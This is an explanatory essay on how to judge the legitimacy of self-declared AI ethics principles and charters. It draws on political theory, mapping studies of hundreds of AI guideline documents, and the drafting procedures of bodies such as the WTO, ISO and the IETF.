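# How to judge the legitimacy of self-declared AI ethics standards and charters

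## What counts as a self-declared standard and what legitimacy means

Since the mid-2010s, companies, campaign groups, professional bodies and private individuals have published hundreds of documents about how people should build and use artificial intelligence (AI). Most of these issuers have no public mandate, because no legislature asked them to write and no electorate can vote them out. They still address their rules to developers, governments and sometimes everybody. A *self-declared standard* is a document that sets out how people should build or use AI and whose issuer has no legal power to impose it. Whether anyone has a reason to follow such a standard is a question about legitimacy. Political theorists have studied similar questions for decades, mostly about trade bodies, climate treaties and timber labels.

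### Principles, charters, commitments, technical standards and law

It helps to classify these documents by who issued them, whom the issuer wants to influence, how precise the wording is, and what happens to somebody who ignores them, because their titles don't reliably show what they are.

| Type | Issuer | Addressee | Precision | Consequence of breach | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principles | Anyone | Often nobody in particular | Low | Usually none | Asilomar AI Principles (2017) |
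| Charter | Campaign groups, coalitions, individuals | Those whom the authors invite to endorse it | Low to middling | Criticism, perhaps removal from a list of signatories | Toronto Declaration (2018) |
| Commitment | A named organisation | The organisation itself | Varies | Embarrassment, lost custom, occasionally a claim for misleading the public | Microsoft's facial recognition principles (2018) |
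| Technical standard | Standards bodies | Organisations that choose to use it | High | A failed audit or a lost certificate | ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI systems |
| Law | A legislature | Everyone in the jurisdiction who fits the description | High, though standards often fill in the detail | Fines, orders, exclusion from the market | The European Union's AI Act (in force since 2024) |

*From Principles to Process* (Yilma, 2025) draws on the legal philosopher Joseph Raz to explain that principles are vague because they leave open who must act and "prescribe highly unspecified actions". For example, the Asilomar principles, which came out of a conference on beneficial AI, include the hope that AI will benefit as many people as possible, which is too vague for anyone to fail an audit against it. Unlike most AI principles, which rest only on their writers' say-so, the Toronto Declaration,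 a charter on equality and non-discrimination, bases its case on human rights law and can therefore rely on duties that states already have.

Microsoft also used the word "principles" in 2018, but for its own work on facial recognition. That makes the document a commitment, meaning a public promise by a named organisation about its own conduct. The difference matters for legitimacy because a company doesn't need anyone's permission to set rules for itself.

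Having a mandate is also different from having the power to bind. UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI carries no penalty for a company that ignores it, but UNESCO acts for its member states, so the recommendation is not self-declared. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, cannot impose its standards, so ISO/IEC 42001 falls under the definition, although its drafters follow far more settled procedures than most charter drafters. A voluntary text can also acquire legal weight later. Unver's *From Technocracy to Democracy* explains that, under Article 40 of the AI Act, a provider of a high-risk system is presumed to comply with the law if it follows a harmonised standard, which the European standards bodies write for this purpose. The standard remains formally optional, but few providers will want to do without it.

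### Four questions that people run together

Suppose a campaign group publishes a rule that no hospital should use a diagnostic model until outsiders have tested it. One can ask whether the rule is right, whether hospitals ought to follow it because this group issued it, whether hospitals and patients believe they ought to, and whether hospitals in fact test their models.

The answer to one of these questions doesn't determine the answers to the others. A hospital may test its models because its insurer requires it, even if nobody there has heard of the group. Or every hospital director may admire the group and sign its charter without changing anything.

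Established terms distinguish the two middle questions. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, call an institution legitimate in the normative sense when it has the right to rule, and in the sociological sense when people widely believe it has that right. By extension, a standard has *normative legitimacy* if it deserves people's compliance, whatever they think of it, and *sociological legitimacy* if the relevant people believe it deserves compliance.

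According to Buchanan and Keohane, whether rules deserve compliance depends on whether people have a content-independent reason to comply, meaning a reason that does not depend on judging the particular rule to be a good one. In their example, someone who joined a club and agreed to its rules has a reason to follow even the ones she finds useless. If the hospital director reads the group's rule and is persuaded by the argument for it, it makes no difference who issued the rule. Legitimacy starts to matter only when she thinks a clause is mistaken and must decide whether to follow it anyway because of who issued it and how. For most AI charters she probably would not, and many of the people who wrote them would not expect her to.

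Whether a standard's content is right should be treated separately from whether the standard has authority, but writers on AI ethics do not always do this. Yilma, for instance, uses "substantive legitimacy" for the pertinence of what the principles contain and "procedural legitimacy" for who produced them and how. This usage is reasonable, but it applies one word to both being right and having authority. Buchanan and Keohane give two arguments for distinguishing justice from legitimacy. First, people disagree about what justice requires, so if they supported only institutions they thought fully just, they would never support the same ones. Second, progress towards justice itself needs working institutions, so refusing to support any but a perfect one would hinder that progress. Both arguments also apply to AI, where people who agree that a model should be fair disagree about what fairness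 is. Buchanan and Keohane do not separate justice and legitimacy completely, though, since they do not accept that an extremely unjust institution can be legitimate.

People who judge a standard legitimate may not act on that judgement. *From Judgment to Action* (2026) observes that research on perceived legitimacy has mostly assumed that people support what they find appropriate. This assumption matters a lot for AI charters, because a signature is at best evidence that the signatory finds the charter appropriate.

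### Why people accept an organisation

The most widely used account of sociological legitimacy comes from a study of organisations, *Managing Legitimacy* (Suchman, 1995), which distinguishes three forms. *Pragmatic legitimacy* rests on the audience's self-interest, as when a start-up adopts a code because its largest customer asks for it. *Moral legitimacy* rests on normative approval, as when the founders think adopting the code is right. *Cognitive legitimacy* rests on comprehensibility and on being taken for granted, as when a new engineer fills in the firm's standard form for documenting a model, never considering that firms once worked without one.

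The term "moral legitimacy" is easy to misread because, like Suchman's other two forms, it describes an audience's judgement. If the public approves of a charter because a film star launched it, the charter has moral legitimacy in Suchman's sense but may have no normative legitimacy. Recent work in this tradition, such as *Microlevel Judgments of Organizational Legitimacy* (Thaler et al., 2026), still treats legitimacy as a perception built up from individual and collective judgements. A good survey can measure these judgements but can't establish whether they are correct.

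### Input, output and throughput

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf asked what could make the European Union democratically legitimate. Schmidt's *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* recounts that he distinguished two kinds of legitimacy. *Input legitimacy* comes from participation by the people, above all through elections, and *output legitimacy* comes from solving problems effectively for the people. Scharpf thought both were necessary, but concluded that the Union had to rely on output because its citizens do not directly elect a government and do not share a strong enough identity to see majority decisions as their own.

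Schmidt argued that this left out the process between input and output. She calls the quality of that process *throughput legitimacy*, meaning how effective, accountable and transparent it is, and how open it is to the people it affects. In *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, Schmidt (2019) gives input, output and throughput legitimacy the plainer labels of political, performance and procedural legitimacy.

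Her most useful claim is about how they interact. Good results can make up for thin participation, and strong participation can make up for poor results. A good procedure will not persuade the public to overlook bad results, but a corrupt, biased or incompetent one casts doubt on both the results and the participation.

A private group that writes a charter for AI is in a weaker position than the Union because it has no electorate, so it too must rely on output for legitimacy. But a newly published charter has no output. Nobody has applied it yet, and years may pass before anyone can say whether it improved a single system. Until then, the group can rely only on its procedure. On Schmidt's account, bad procedure can destroy a document's legitimacy, but good procedure is not enough to establish it. Schmidt was writing about a whole polity rather than a drafting committee, so the comparison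 is loose, but it gives some reason to doubt that wide consultation could be enough by itself. Unver finds that those who govern AI often make the opposite mistake of putting output first, in the form of efficiency and accuracy, and letting participation decline.

### Institutions that no electorate authorised

Buchanan and Keohane wrote about bodies such as the World Trade Organization (WTO), for which nobody can hold the relevant election. They reject three simple standards of legitimacy. The consent of states is not enough, because many states are themselves illegitimate and cannot confer legitimacy. Counting only the consent of democratic states helps, but weak democracies can hardly stay out of the WTO, and consent they cannot refuse does little to make it legitimate. Global democracy would need a global public, which does not exist.

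In their place they propose what they call the Complex Standard. Democratic states should continue to consent to the institution. The institution should also meet three substantive conditions:

- *Minimal moral acceptability*: it does not persist in violating the least controversial human rights.
- *Comparative benefit*: it provides something that no feasible alternative would provide significantly better.
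- *Institutional integrity*: its conduct does not depart egregiously from its own declared procedures and goals.

They hold that an institution has a stronger claim to legitimacy the more of these three considerations it meets and the more fully it meets them. Their example of failed integrity is the United Nations' Oil-for-Food Program in Iraq. More than half of the participating companies paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks, and the officials in charge did not follow the UN's own accountability procedures.

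The rest of the standard addresses the problem that outsiders usually cannot tell whether an institution meets the three conditions, because insiders hold the information. Buchanan and Keohane compare this to buying a used car, where a seller's refusal to let a mechanic inspect it gives the buyer reason for suspicion. Similarly, an institution should be presumed illegitimate if its officials persistently withhold what critics would need to assess it. They add that openness to the existing overseers is not enough. The World Bank, for example, has long been highly accountable, but to its biggest donors. Outsiders must also be able to contest who the overseers are and what they look for.

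The conditions were not written for private AI bodies, none of which has the continuing consent of democratic states. That lack of consent would count heavily against a body that claimed to rule, but most claim less, and the other conditions make a usable checklist for them. Comparative benefit is difficult to apply, because the alternative to a new charter may be a better existing charter or a statute. The used-car test is the easiest to use. Anyone can ask the body behind a charter for its drafting record, its funders and its evidence that signatories comply, and check what it provides.

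### Private rule-makers

Bernstein and Cashore (2007), in *Can non-state global governance be legitimate?*, come closest to the case of AI standards because they studied private bodies that set out to govern companies without state backing. Their leading example is the Forest Stewardship Council, which environmental and social groups founded in 1993 after governments had failed to agree on a binding forest convention. The Council gives equal voting weight to its environmental, social and economic chambers, excludes governments from formal participation, and requires auditors to certify companies against its rules. In the full text, reprinted in the Munk School of Global Affairs' *Munk Monitor* (2011), they stress that companies choose whether to join but must comply once they have, whereas most corporate codes remain discretionary even for those who sign.

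Bernstein and Cashore call the goal of such a body *political legitimacy*, by which they mean that a community accepts shared rule as appropriate and justified. Members show this acceptance when they stop recalculating, at every decision, whether to stay. Bernstein and Cashore describe three phases. In the first, firms join out of self-interest, starting with those whose practices already nearly meet the rules. In the second, the body needs firms that are further from meeting them. Without strong demand from buyers, it can attract these firms only by holding its requirements steady or lowering them, but campaign groups expect the requirements to rise. If the parties come to share norms, the body reaches the last phase, in which they still quarrel within the system but no longer dispute whether to have it.

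No body had fully reached that phase when they wrote. They drew on more than 230 interviews, mostly about forestry, to build the framework, but did not set out to test it. The framework describes the obstacles carefully, but it is weaker evidence that anyone overcomes them.

The forestry dilemma also shows that different kinds of legitimacy can change in different directions. *Legitimacy in intergovernmental and non-state global governance* (Bernstein 2011) reports research in five countries on how forest companies judged the Council. Most asked whether joining would prevent boycotts, improve their reputation or open a niche market. Environmental groups asked what happened in the forest, and refused to accept schemes that looked lax. If the Council relaxed a logging rule to bring in more firms, adoption and its pragmatic legitimacy among companies would rise, while its moral legitimacy among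 campaigners would fall. Its input legitimacy would stay the same, because the same three chambers voted. Its output legitimacy could rise or fall, because the rule would protect each hectare less but cover more hectares. A report that "legitimacy increased" would be right about companies, but it would not show whether the relaxed rule deserves compliance.

### Why advice needs less legitimacy than command

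Philosophers who write about the state usually take "legitimate" to mean that citizens must obey all the state's rules, and that officials may use force to make them obey and may exclude rivals. Buchanan and Keohane consider this too strong for global institutions, which generally claim no such powers. Bernstein states the general rule that legitimacy concerns only the scope of authority an institution claims. He applies it to the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, whose negotiators let states choose how to meet their targets and did not legislate for firms. He expected that a successor treaty would face greater requirements for legitimacy if it reached further.

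Legitimacy also depends on who is claiming it. Bernstein found that private labelling schemes faced stricter demands for participation and transparency than the Kyoto Protocol did, partly because they had no public authority to rely on. Groups that declare their own AI standards also lack public authority, so their legitimacy depends heavily on how much they claim.

An essayist who publishes ten rules for chatbots and invites readers to take what they like claims almost no authority. Readers can judge each rule on its merits, and the essayist owes them honesty and perhaps some competence. A company that promises to test its own models binds only itself, and members of an association who agree to a code have given themselves a reason to keep it. Authors need much stronger justification when they try to impose a standard on people who never agreed to it, for example by calling non-signatories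 irresponsible or by pressing insurers and public buyers to demand compliance. Those people can fairly ask who gave the authors the right, and it is not enough for the authors to reply that they thought hard about the matter.

However, a document's wording can understate the claim it makes. A harmonised standard under the AI Act is formally voluntary, but Unver describes its effect as regulatory. Consent can also be less free than it appears. Buchanan and Keohane's point about weak states' consent to the WTO applies equally to a small firm whose main customers all require the same certificate. It therefore helps to ask what a party would lose by refusing, even if the document is labelled voluntary.

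### Four tests

People who defend a self-declared standard usually appeal to one of four things, and each bears on a different part of the theory.

An **open process** matters for input and throughput legitimacy, which concern who took part and whether outsiders could see and influence what happened. It matters most for standards that affect people who did not sign them.

**Expertise** bears on output legitimacy before there are any results, because the authors' knowledge is a reason to expect good ones. It can also supply a modest content-independent reason to follow the standard, like the reason a patient has to follow medical advice she cannot check.

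**Adoption** can mean public endorsement, internal rules or changed behaviour. It is mainly evidence of sociological legitimacy, often of the pragmatic or cognitive sort, and bears on normative legitimacy only indirectly. Wide adoption is part of a standard's output when the benefit comes from everyone doing the same thing. Otherwise, a large number of signatures may show only that signing was easy.

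**Enforcement** means monitoring conduct and attaching a consequence to a breach. It matters for throughput legitimacy, because no one is accountable without it, and for Buchanan and Keohane's condition of integrity. It also matters for output legitimacy, because an issuer that never checks its signatories does not know whether its standard has achieved anything.

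## What studies of hundreds of AI principles documents found

People who publish a new charter can defend it by pointing out that hundreds of other groups have already written much the same thing, which is quicker than defending its process, expertise, adoption or enforcement. Companies, ministries, trade unions and the Vatican all want AI to be fair and transparent, so they can argue that a charter asking for the same is hardly one group's private opinion.

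The argument from convergence rests on *mapping studies*, in which researchers collect many principles documents and code their content, authors and origin. These studies are also the best record of who writes such documents and what force those documents have, so the results are useful even to a reader who rejects the argument.

### How a mapping study works

Researchers who map AI principles search for documents, decide which to include, code the text and count the codes, all of which takes a lot of judgement. In the best-known example, *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines*, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) asked whether a global agreement on ethical AI was emerging.

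Company principles and ministry reports are hard to search for because scholarly databases do not index them. Jobin and colleagues had found 84 documents when they stopped searching on 23 April 2019. They took 27 from four web pages that already listed such texts and found another 28 through Google searches for phrases such as "AI principles" and "ethical AI". The reference lists of these documents led them to 17 more, and they added the last 12 later.

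"The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines" included a document only if it was in English, German, French, Italian or Greek, came from an institution, referred to AI in its title or description, and recommended a course of action on moral grounds. These criteria would have excluded a private individual's manifesto, even a widely read one.

One researcher then tagged every relevant passage in the 84 documents. This produced 3,457 tags, of which 1,180 concerned ethical principles. Two researchers sorted the tags into 13 categories, which they merged into 11, and counted the documents in which each category appeared.

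Such a count doesn't measure how much weight an issuer gives to a principle or exactly what the issuer wants. The category of justice and fairness, for instance, covers equality, diversity, accessibility, redress and the chance to challenge a decision, so a company that wants more varied training data and a union that wants a right of appeal each add one to the same total.

### What the main studies counted

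Transparency was the most common principle in the 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues reviewed, appearing in 73. Justice and fairness appeared in 68, non-maleficence (the duty to avoid harm) and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. Sustainability appeared in only 14, dignity in 13 and solidarity in 6. No principle appeared in all 84. The field was young, with 88% of the documents dating from after 2016. Jobin and colleagues concluded that a global convergence was emerging around the five leading principles, but that issuers differed substantially over what the principles meant, why they mattered, whom they concerned and how to put them into practice.

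Of the 84 documents, private companies issued 19, government agencies 18, and intergovernmental or supranational bodies 8. Nearly a third therefore came from public bodies and are not self-declared standards. A campaign group that cites all 84 in support of its own charter is relying partly on the authority of governments. Only 24 documents were meant for the issuer's own members, staff or similar insiders, and that figure is the closest the study comes to a count of commitments. Another 13 did not specify an audience.

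Hagendorff (2019), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, selected 21 documents that he considered relevant to the international debate, rather than trying to collect every AI ethics document (the journal version of 2020 has 22). He left out most national documents, except those of the European Union, the United States and China, and included company principles only if they were well known. Privacy, accountability and fairness each appeared in 17 of the 21. The documents ranged from 75 words, for Microsoft's list, to more than 108,000, for one edition of *Ethically Aligned Design* from the engineers' association IEEE, but each counts as one document.

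Hagendorff paid more attention to what the 21 documents in his sample left out. Only one dealt with hidden burdens such as energy use and the labour of content moderators, only two with protecting whistleblowers, and only two contained any real technical explanation. He also reported that none discussed existential threats from AI. This is hard to accept, because his sample includes the Asilomar principles, one of which is about planning for catastrophic and existential risks. He generally counted an issue only if a document gave it at least a paragraph, but he exempted documents made up entirely of brief mentions, such as the Asilomar list. When a mapping study reports that no document raises a topic, it is worth checking one or two of them.

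In early 2018, Jessica Fjeld of Harvard University felt she was hearing about a new set of principles every other day, and she wanted "some kind of yardstick" (Berkman Klein Center, 2020). In 2020, she and her colleagues published *Principled Artificial Intelligence*, which compares 36 prominent documents under eight themes. Fairness and non-discrimination appeared in all 36, according to the summary in *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023).

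The three studies largely agree on which principles lead, but not on how common they are:

| Principle | Jobin and colleagues, 84 documents | Hagendorff, 21 documents | Fjeld and colleagues, 36 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness or justice | 81% | 81% | 100% |
| Transparency | 87% | 71% | 94% |
| Accountability or responsibility | 71% | 81% | 97% |
| Safety or avoiding harm | 71% | 71% | 81% |
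| Privacy | 56% | 81% | 97% |

Privacy appears in 56% of the documents Jobin and colleagues sampled and 97% of those Fjeld's team sampled. Selection probably explains part of the difference. Fjeld's team left out documents about a single application of AI, while Jobin and colleagues kept statements on radiology and on the courts. The rest may come from how each team defined its categories. The percentages describe these particular samples and shouldn't be read as estimates for all AI principles documents.

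Corrêa and colleagues thought all these samples were too small and objected to choosing documents by prominence, since a study of consensus should include obscure views. They collected 200 documents from 37 countries in five languages and sorted the content into 17 principles. The familiar principles were again the most common, but governments most often asked for transparency, companies for reliability, and civil society groups for fairness.

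The results on form matter more for legitimacy. Of the 200 documents, 56% only made recommendations, 24% proposed self-regulation or voluntary commitments, and 20% proposed regulation by a state. About 98% offered guidance without legal force and 4.5% proposed binding rules, with a small overlap because a document could do both. Even among documents from governments, which can make law, only 18.7% proposed binding rules. Of the 200 documents, 132 name no author, so readers can't look up the writers' expertise or employers.

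Their figure for practical tools, such as checklists or software for detecting bias, is less dependable. The published results put the share of documents with such tools at 2% (4 documents), while the preprint of the same study, *Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2022), put it at 27% (54 documents). A dropped digit may explain the difference, but neither figure should be the only support for an argument.

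In a larger study, *Mapping AI Ethics* (2024), Gornet, Delarue and colleagues started with 730 documents cited in earlier studies and lists. They excluded documents that they could not open, had no final English version, did not discuss AI ethics, or were binding or purely descriptive, which left 436. To test their judgement, three of the four authors annotated a tenth of the original documents a second time without seeing the earlier labels. Their agreement was 0.71, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The only longer list they knew of, the Council of Europe's, had 595 entries and overlapped heavily with theirs.

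Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly relied on these older counts. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) finds overall consensus across the frameworks, but little evidence that they have changed how people design AI. *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools* (2026) also describes a convergence on core principles and repeats the critics' complaint that the guidelines are "toothless". *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) examines newer texts, up to August 2025, but only 13 of them, all from supranational bodies. Eight came from the European Union, and the AI Act was the only regulation among them.

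### How many documents have a sanction behind them

While academics coded principles, AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit organisation in Berlin, examined what would happen to an issuer or signatory who ignored them. Its *Ethical AI guidelines* (2019) covered the first 83 entries in a public inventory. Of the 21 that were voluntary commitments, quality seals or similar, three mentioned any oversight. The other 18 may have had unpublished oversight arrangements. By the following spring, the inventory had grown to more than 160 documents, and *In the realm of paper tigers* (Haas and Gießler, 2020) reported practical enforcement mechanisms in only ten, or about 6%.

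AlgorithmWatch's *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory* (2020) does not set a high bar for a "binding agreement". The issuer must have the means to sanction a breach, and an ethics board or ombudsperson with the power to question a company's decision is enough. AlgorithmWatch gives eight entries in the archived list this label. Three are government documents, two from Canada and one from the White House, and five are from private bodies. One of the five is Google's external advisory council on AI, which Google dissolved in April 2019, little more than a week after announcing it. The label does not show whether issuers actually sanction breaches.

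AlgorithmWatch ran the inventory without dedicated funding, tried and failed to crowdsource its upkeep, and stopped accepting submissions in April 2024. The front page lists the last update as April 2020, before ChatGPT existed. The documents that Corrêa and colleagues collected are mostly as old, with 129 of the 200 dating from 2017 to 2019. They remark that generative AI has made truthfulness more urgent, one of the principles that issuers mentioned least. Any agreement reached in 2018 therefore gives limited help to somebody writing a charter for AI agents in 2026.

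### Whether the documents agree on anything definite

However many documents share a principle, the argument from convergence holds only if their issuers agree on something definite and reached that agreement more or less separately. For the agreement to count as global, the issuers must also together speak for the people AI affects.

Fairness appears in most documents in every sample, but the documents don't always mean the same thing by it. Corrêa and colleagues compare two definitions. In a policy paper by the Internet Society, a body that promotes an open internet, fairness means that AI "provides socio-economic opportunities for all". In the principles of New Zealand's AI Forum, it means that AI systems "do not unjustly harm". A coder who maps the two documents records "fairness" for both. Yet if a bank's lending model judges every applicant accurately, but the bank offers loans only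 in rich districts, the model arguably harms nobody unjustly and so meets the New Zealand definition. It fails the Internet Society's because it does nothing for people in poor districts.

Documents also differ in what they mean by transparency. Corrêa and colleagues note in the preprint that the framework of the Chinese company Tencent includes audits of algorithms and a right to know, whereas a guide from the accounting firm PwC says people should be able to "look under the hood" but doesn't mention audits or rights. A firm could meet PwC's standard with a well-designed explanation screen, without letting outsiders examine its model.

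These differences often follow the issuer's interests, and many issuers seem to adopt a shared term but define it to fit what they already wanted. Jobin and colleagues found that data protection offices and non-profits were the main proponents of audits, while companies mostly suggested technical solutions. Companies also tended to name their customers as the people AI should benefit, whereas other issuers named everyone, humanity or "all sentient creatures".

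The counts also don't show how issuers would settle a conflict between principles. In an example from Jobin and colleagues, developers may need larger and more diverse datasets to reduce bias, but privacy requires giving people more control over their data, including the power to withhold it. Two organisations can endorse both principles and still make opposite decisions about the same dataset.

### How many independent opinions there are

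Agreement among the 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues reviewed would be stronger evidence if the documents were independent, but the people who write AI principles regularly read each other's work. The 2018 AI4People framework came from comparing six earlier sets of principles, including Asilomar's, and Jobin and colleagues count it alongside all six. The G20 drew its 2019 principles from the OECD's recommendation of the same year, and AlgorithmWatch lists both. Hagendorff left out a book on AI codes because he thought it merely repeated the Asilomar principles, but his 21 documents still include three reports from one institute, AI Now, and two versions of *Ethically Aligned Design*.

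A few texts are also cited widely. *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics?* (2022) identified 110 papers by Chinese academics that referred to ethical guidelines, and more than half of the papers referred to European ones. Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics appeared in 37 papers, compared with 21 for the Chinese government's own governance principles. These counts cover scholars rather than the people who draft principles, but they do show how few common references there are.

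Issuers can also arrive at the same list without copying, for reasons that have little to do with whether the list is right. Corrêa and colleagues found that the most common principle changed from year to year, and suggest that scandals may explain some of the changes, such as the 2018 scandal over the consultancy Cambridge Analytica's misuse of Facebook data. Hagendorff noticed that the most popular principles are those for which engineers already have, or could develop, a technical fix. If issuers favour what is in the news and what they know how to build, their lists will look alike.

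The mapping studies also share documents, so they confirm each other less than they appear to. Gornet and colleagues found 18 of Hagendorff's 21 documents in Jobin and colleagues' sample, and 74 of the 83 documents they attribute to that sample in AlgorithmWatch's inventory. Corrêa and colleagues built their sample of 200 from two lists, one of which was that inventory. When the larger study finds the same leading principles as the smaller one, that is partly because they cover some of the same documents. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) combines several reviews, including ones of 84, 70, 47 and 200 documents, to derive minimum requirements for trustworthy AI. Those four samples add up to 401 documents, but a well-known document could be counted four times.

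A standard formula from statistics gives an idea of how much dependence can matter. Treat each document as an estimate, with some error, of what AI ethics requires. If the errors are independent and each has variance *s*², the average of *n* estimates has variance *s*²/*n*. If every pair of errors has the same correlation *r*, the variance of the average rises to *s*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. The *n* documents are then worth only as much as this number of independent ones:

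*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With *n* = 84 and *r* = 0.3, the documents count as 84/25.9, or about 3, independent opinions. Collecting more documents barely helps, because at this correlation the number can never exceed 1/0.3, or about 3.3. The 436 documents that Gornet and colleagues studied would also count as about 3.

The value of 0.3 is an illustrative assumption. With a correlation of 0.1, the 84 documents would be worth about 9 independent opinions, and with 0.01, about 46. The counts cannot be used to estimate the correlation, because the formula concerns shared errors and agreement alone does not reveal those. Two groups may both ask for privacy because each has seen what happens to people without it, or because both consulted the same web page, and the coder would record the same entry in either case. Two-thirds of the documents in the sample of 200 name no author, so it is often impossible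 to find out whether the same person worked on several of them.

### Who is missing from the agreement

Of the 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues found, 34 came from the United States and the United Kingdom. None came from Africa or South America, apart from any that their countries contributed to through international organisations. Four years later, Corrêa and colleagues collected more than twice as many documents, but only one came from Africa and seven from Latin America, compared with 58 from the United States. India had one document, or 0.5% of the sample. *AI Through Ethical Lenses* (2024), a narrower review of guidelines for AI in healthcare, found a similar pattern. It selected eight guidelines, two from intergovernmental organisations and six from high-income countries.

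Some of this imbalance comes from how researchers search. In 2019 AlgorithmWatch's inventory had 12 entries from Germany and 6 from the United States, while a list compiled at about the same time by Jobin and colleagues had 3 from Germany and 20 from the United States. AlgorithmWatch attributed its high German count to language barriers. Corrêa and colleagues read only English, Portuguese, French, German and Spanish, and they argue that African countries are debating AI ethics but that their search was not designed to find that debate. They note that 17 of the African Union's 55 member states have laws on data protection and privacy, and that Mauritius has published an AI strategy.

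The studies do not show whether people in the missing countries would accept or reject the popular principles, so "global convergence" is too strong a phrase. The absence of these countries may also affect which topics look important. Hagendorff found that only one of 21 documents mentioned hidden costs, which include data labelling and content moderation. Many of the people who do that work live in countries such as Kenya, India and the Philippines, and documents written there might well have given it more attention.

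This gap matters more to a charter's input legitimacy than any duplication does. Even if all 84 documents had been written independently, they would only show that issuers agree with each other. Shared vocabulary among a bank, a ministry and a software company does not amount to consent from the patients or job applicants whom AI systems assess.

### What the agreement is good for

Defenders of principles reasonably reply that agreement can be useful without being deep or independent. The preprint by Corrêa and colleagues cites the researcher Elizabeth Seger, who argues that principles are a valuable starting point for discussions about regulation. A legislator who knows that 73 of 84 documents include a call for transparency can skip establishing that it belongs on the agenda and move to the harder question of who must disclose what. Corrêa and colleagues offer their 17 principles as a guide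 to the minimum that future laws should protect.

The agreement also narrows the range of respectable positions, even where the wording is vague. The bank with the lending model may dispute what fairness requires, but it can no longer say that fairness is not its responsibility. Anyone who leaves privacy out of a new charter will have to explain why.

This reply is right about lawmaking, as long as legislators do not assume that the principles mentioned most often are the most important. Solidarity appears in only 6 of the 84 documents, mostly in connection with AI's effects on employment. The fact that few issuers wrote about those effects does not make them minor.

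The reply helps the charter's author much less than it helps the legislator. The legislator already has a mandate and uses the documents as evidence of what a good law might contain, while the charter's author wants them to supply authority she lacks. At most, they support the clauses her charter shares with them. They mostly don't support clauses that go beyond the common list, such as one requiring outsiders to test a diagnostic model before anyone uses it, and readers are likeliest to dispute those clauses.

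## Whether an open drafting process makes a standard legitimate

A campaign group that cannot rely on earlier charters to support its clause on testing diagnostic models can still point to how it wrote the clause. If anyone could join, read the drafts and object, a hospital director who finds the clause too strict may still have a reason to accept it, because she had a fair chance to argue against it and lost.

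Ravit Dotan, a philosopher who works on AI ethics, gives a more practical argument for judging the process. In *Focus on the Process*, she doubts that anyone will find universal AI principles and asks how an outsider could tell whether a company has just picked the convenient ones. She suggests checking whether the company took feedback from experts and diverse stakeholders, published its principles and how it reached them, and revises them periodically. But Dotan is writing about organisations that set principles for themselves. The hospital director doesn't belong to the campaign group, so she can fairly ask more of its procedure than a customer asks of a start-up's.

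### What an outsider can check

"Open" is almost as vague a word as "fair", but it breaks down into questions that have answers:

- Who may take part, who chose them, and what does taking part cost?
- Who decided what the document would cover, and what did they rule out in advance?
- Did the drafters publish drafts and comments while they could still change the text?
- Did they have to answer objections?
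- Who took the final decision, and by what rule?
- Can anyone appeal against the result or have it amended?

A body can do well on some of these and badly on others, so an overall verdict of "open" or "closed" usually hides something.

Trade officials needed answers of this kind long before AI charters existed. Under the World Trade Organization's (WTO's) agreement on technical barriers to trade, governments should generally base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist, so a lot depends on which standards count as international. In 2000 the committee that oversees the agreement adopted six principles for developing them, and it reconfirmed them in 2009, according to the International Trade Centre's *International standards*. In outline, they are:

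- *Transparency*: the body makes its plans, proposals and results available and leaves time for written comments.
- *Openness*: relevant bodies from all WTO members can join without discrimination.
- *Impartiality and consensus*: the procedure favours no supplier, country or region, and the body tries to reconcile conflicting views.
- *Effectiveness and relevance*: the standard meets a real regulatory or market need without distorting competition.
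- *Coherence*: the body avoids duplicating the work of other international bodies.
- *Development dimension*: the body looks for practical ways to help developing countries take part.

McDaniels, Molina and Wijkström (2018), in *How Does the Regular Work of WTO Influence Regional Trade Agreements?*, call this arguably the committee's most important decision in more than twenty years. They studied 260 regional trade agreements to see how far negotiators had adopted the principles. Weiss (2016), writing for the American standards body ASTM, takes the decision to mean that the process is decisive, whatever the body is called. ASTM has an interest in that reading because it competes with better-known international bodies.

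But the committee did not treat open drafting as sufficient. Relevance and coherence concern whether a standard is needed, and a group that adds its own charter to several hundred others has a coherence problem however openly it drafts.

### Formal consensus at ISO

ISO and the IEC, its sister organisation for electrical standards, explicitly tie their joint procedures to the WTO principles. Under the rules in ISO/IEC (2026), the members are national standards bodies, so to take part, a company or patient group has to persuade its national body to appoint its expert or obtain a formal liaison role.

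A committee circulates a draft to its members for at least eight weeks and must respond to every comment. The chair then judges whether there is consensus, meaning general agreement without "sustained opposition" on substantial issues from "any important part of the concerned interests". The committee's leaders also decide, case by case, which interests count as concerned. They must hear sustained opposition and try in good faith to resolve it, but opponents have no veto.

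Next, the national bodies vote. A draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from the committee's active members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Suppose 30 active members and 10 other national bodies vote. If 21 active members vote yes, the draft meets the first condition with 70%. But if the other 9 active members and 2 of the other national bodies vote no, 11 of the 40 votes (27.5%) are against and the draft fails. Abstentions don't count, and neither does a no vote without technical comments. An active member that objects to a decision can appeal to a higher level within eight weeks, though an appeal about a draft must raise a question of principle or a threat to ISO's or the IEC's reputation.

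This procedure handles objections and appeals better than almost any AI charter, but it does much less for the general public. Journalists may not attend meetings, participants may not comment publicly on what others said there, and committee secretaries must destroy recordings once members have approved the minutes. These rules may let people negotiate more frankly, but a patient who wants to know which company opposed a clause, and why, will probably never find out.

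### Rough consensus and running code

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the standards that run the Internet, has no members. *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2010) describes its process. An advisory board approves a working group on a problem, and anyone may then post a draft to a public repository. Participants argue about it on e-mail lists and at three meetings a year. When the group's chair thinks it has reached "rough consensus", the chair asks the group for final comments. The board later asks the whole IETF for comments before deciding whether to publish.

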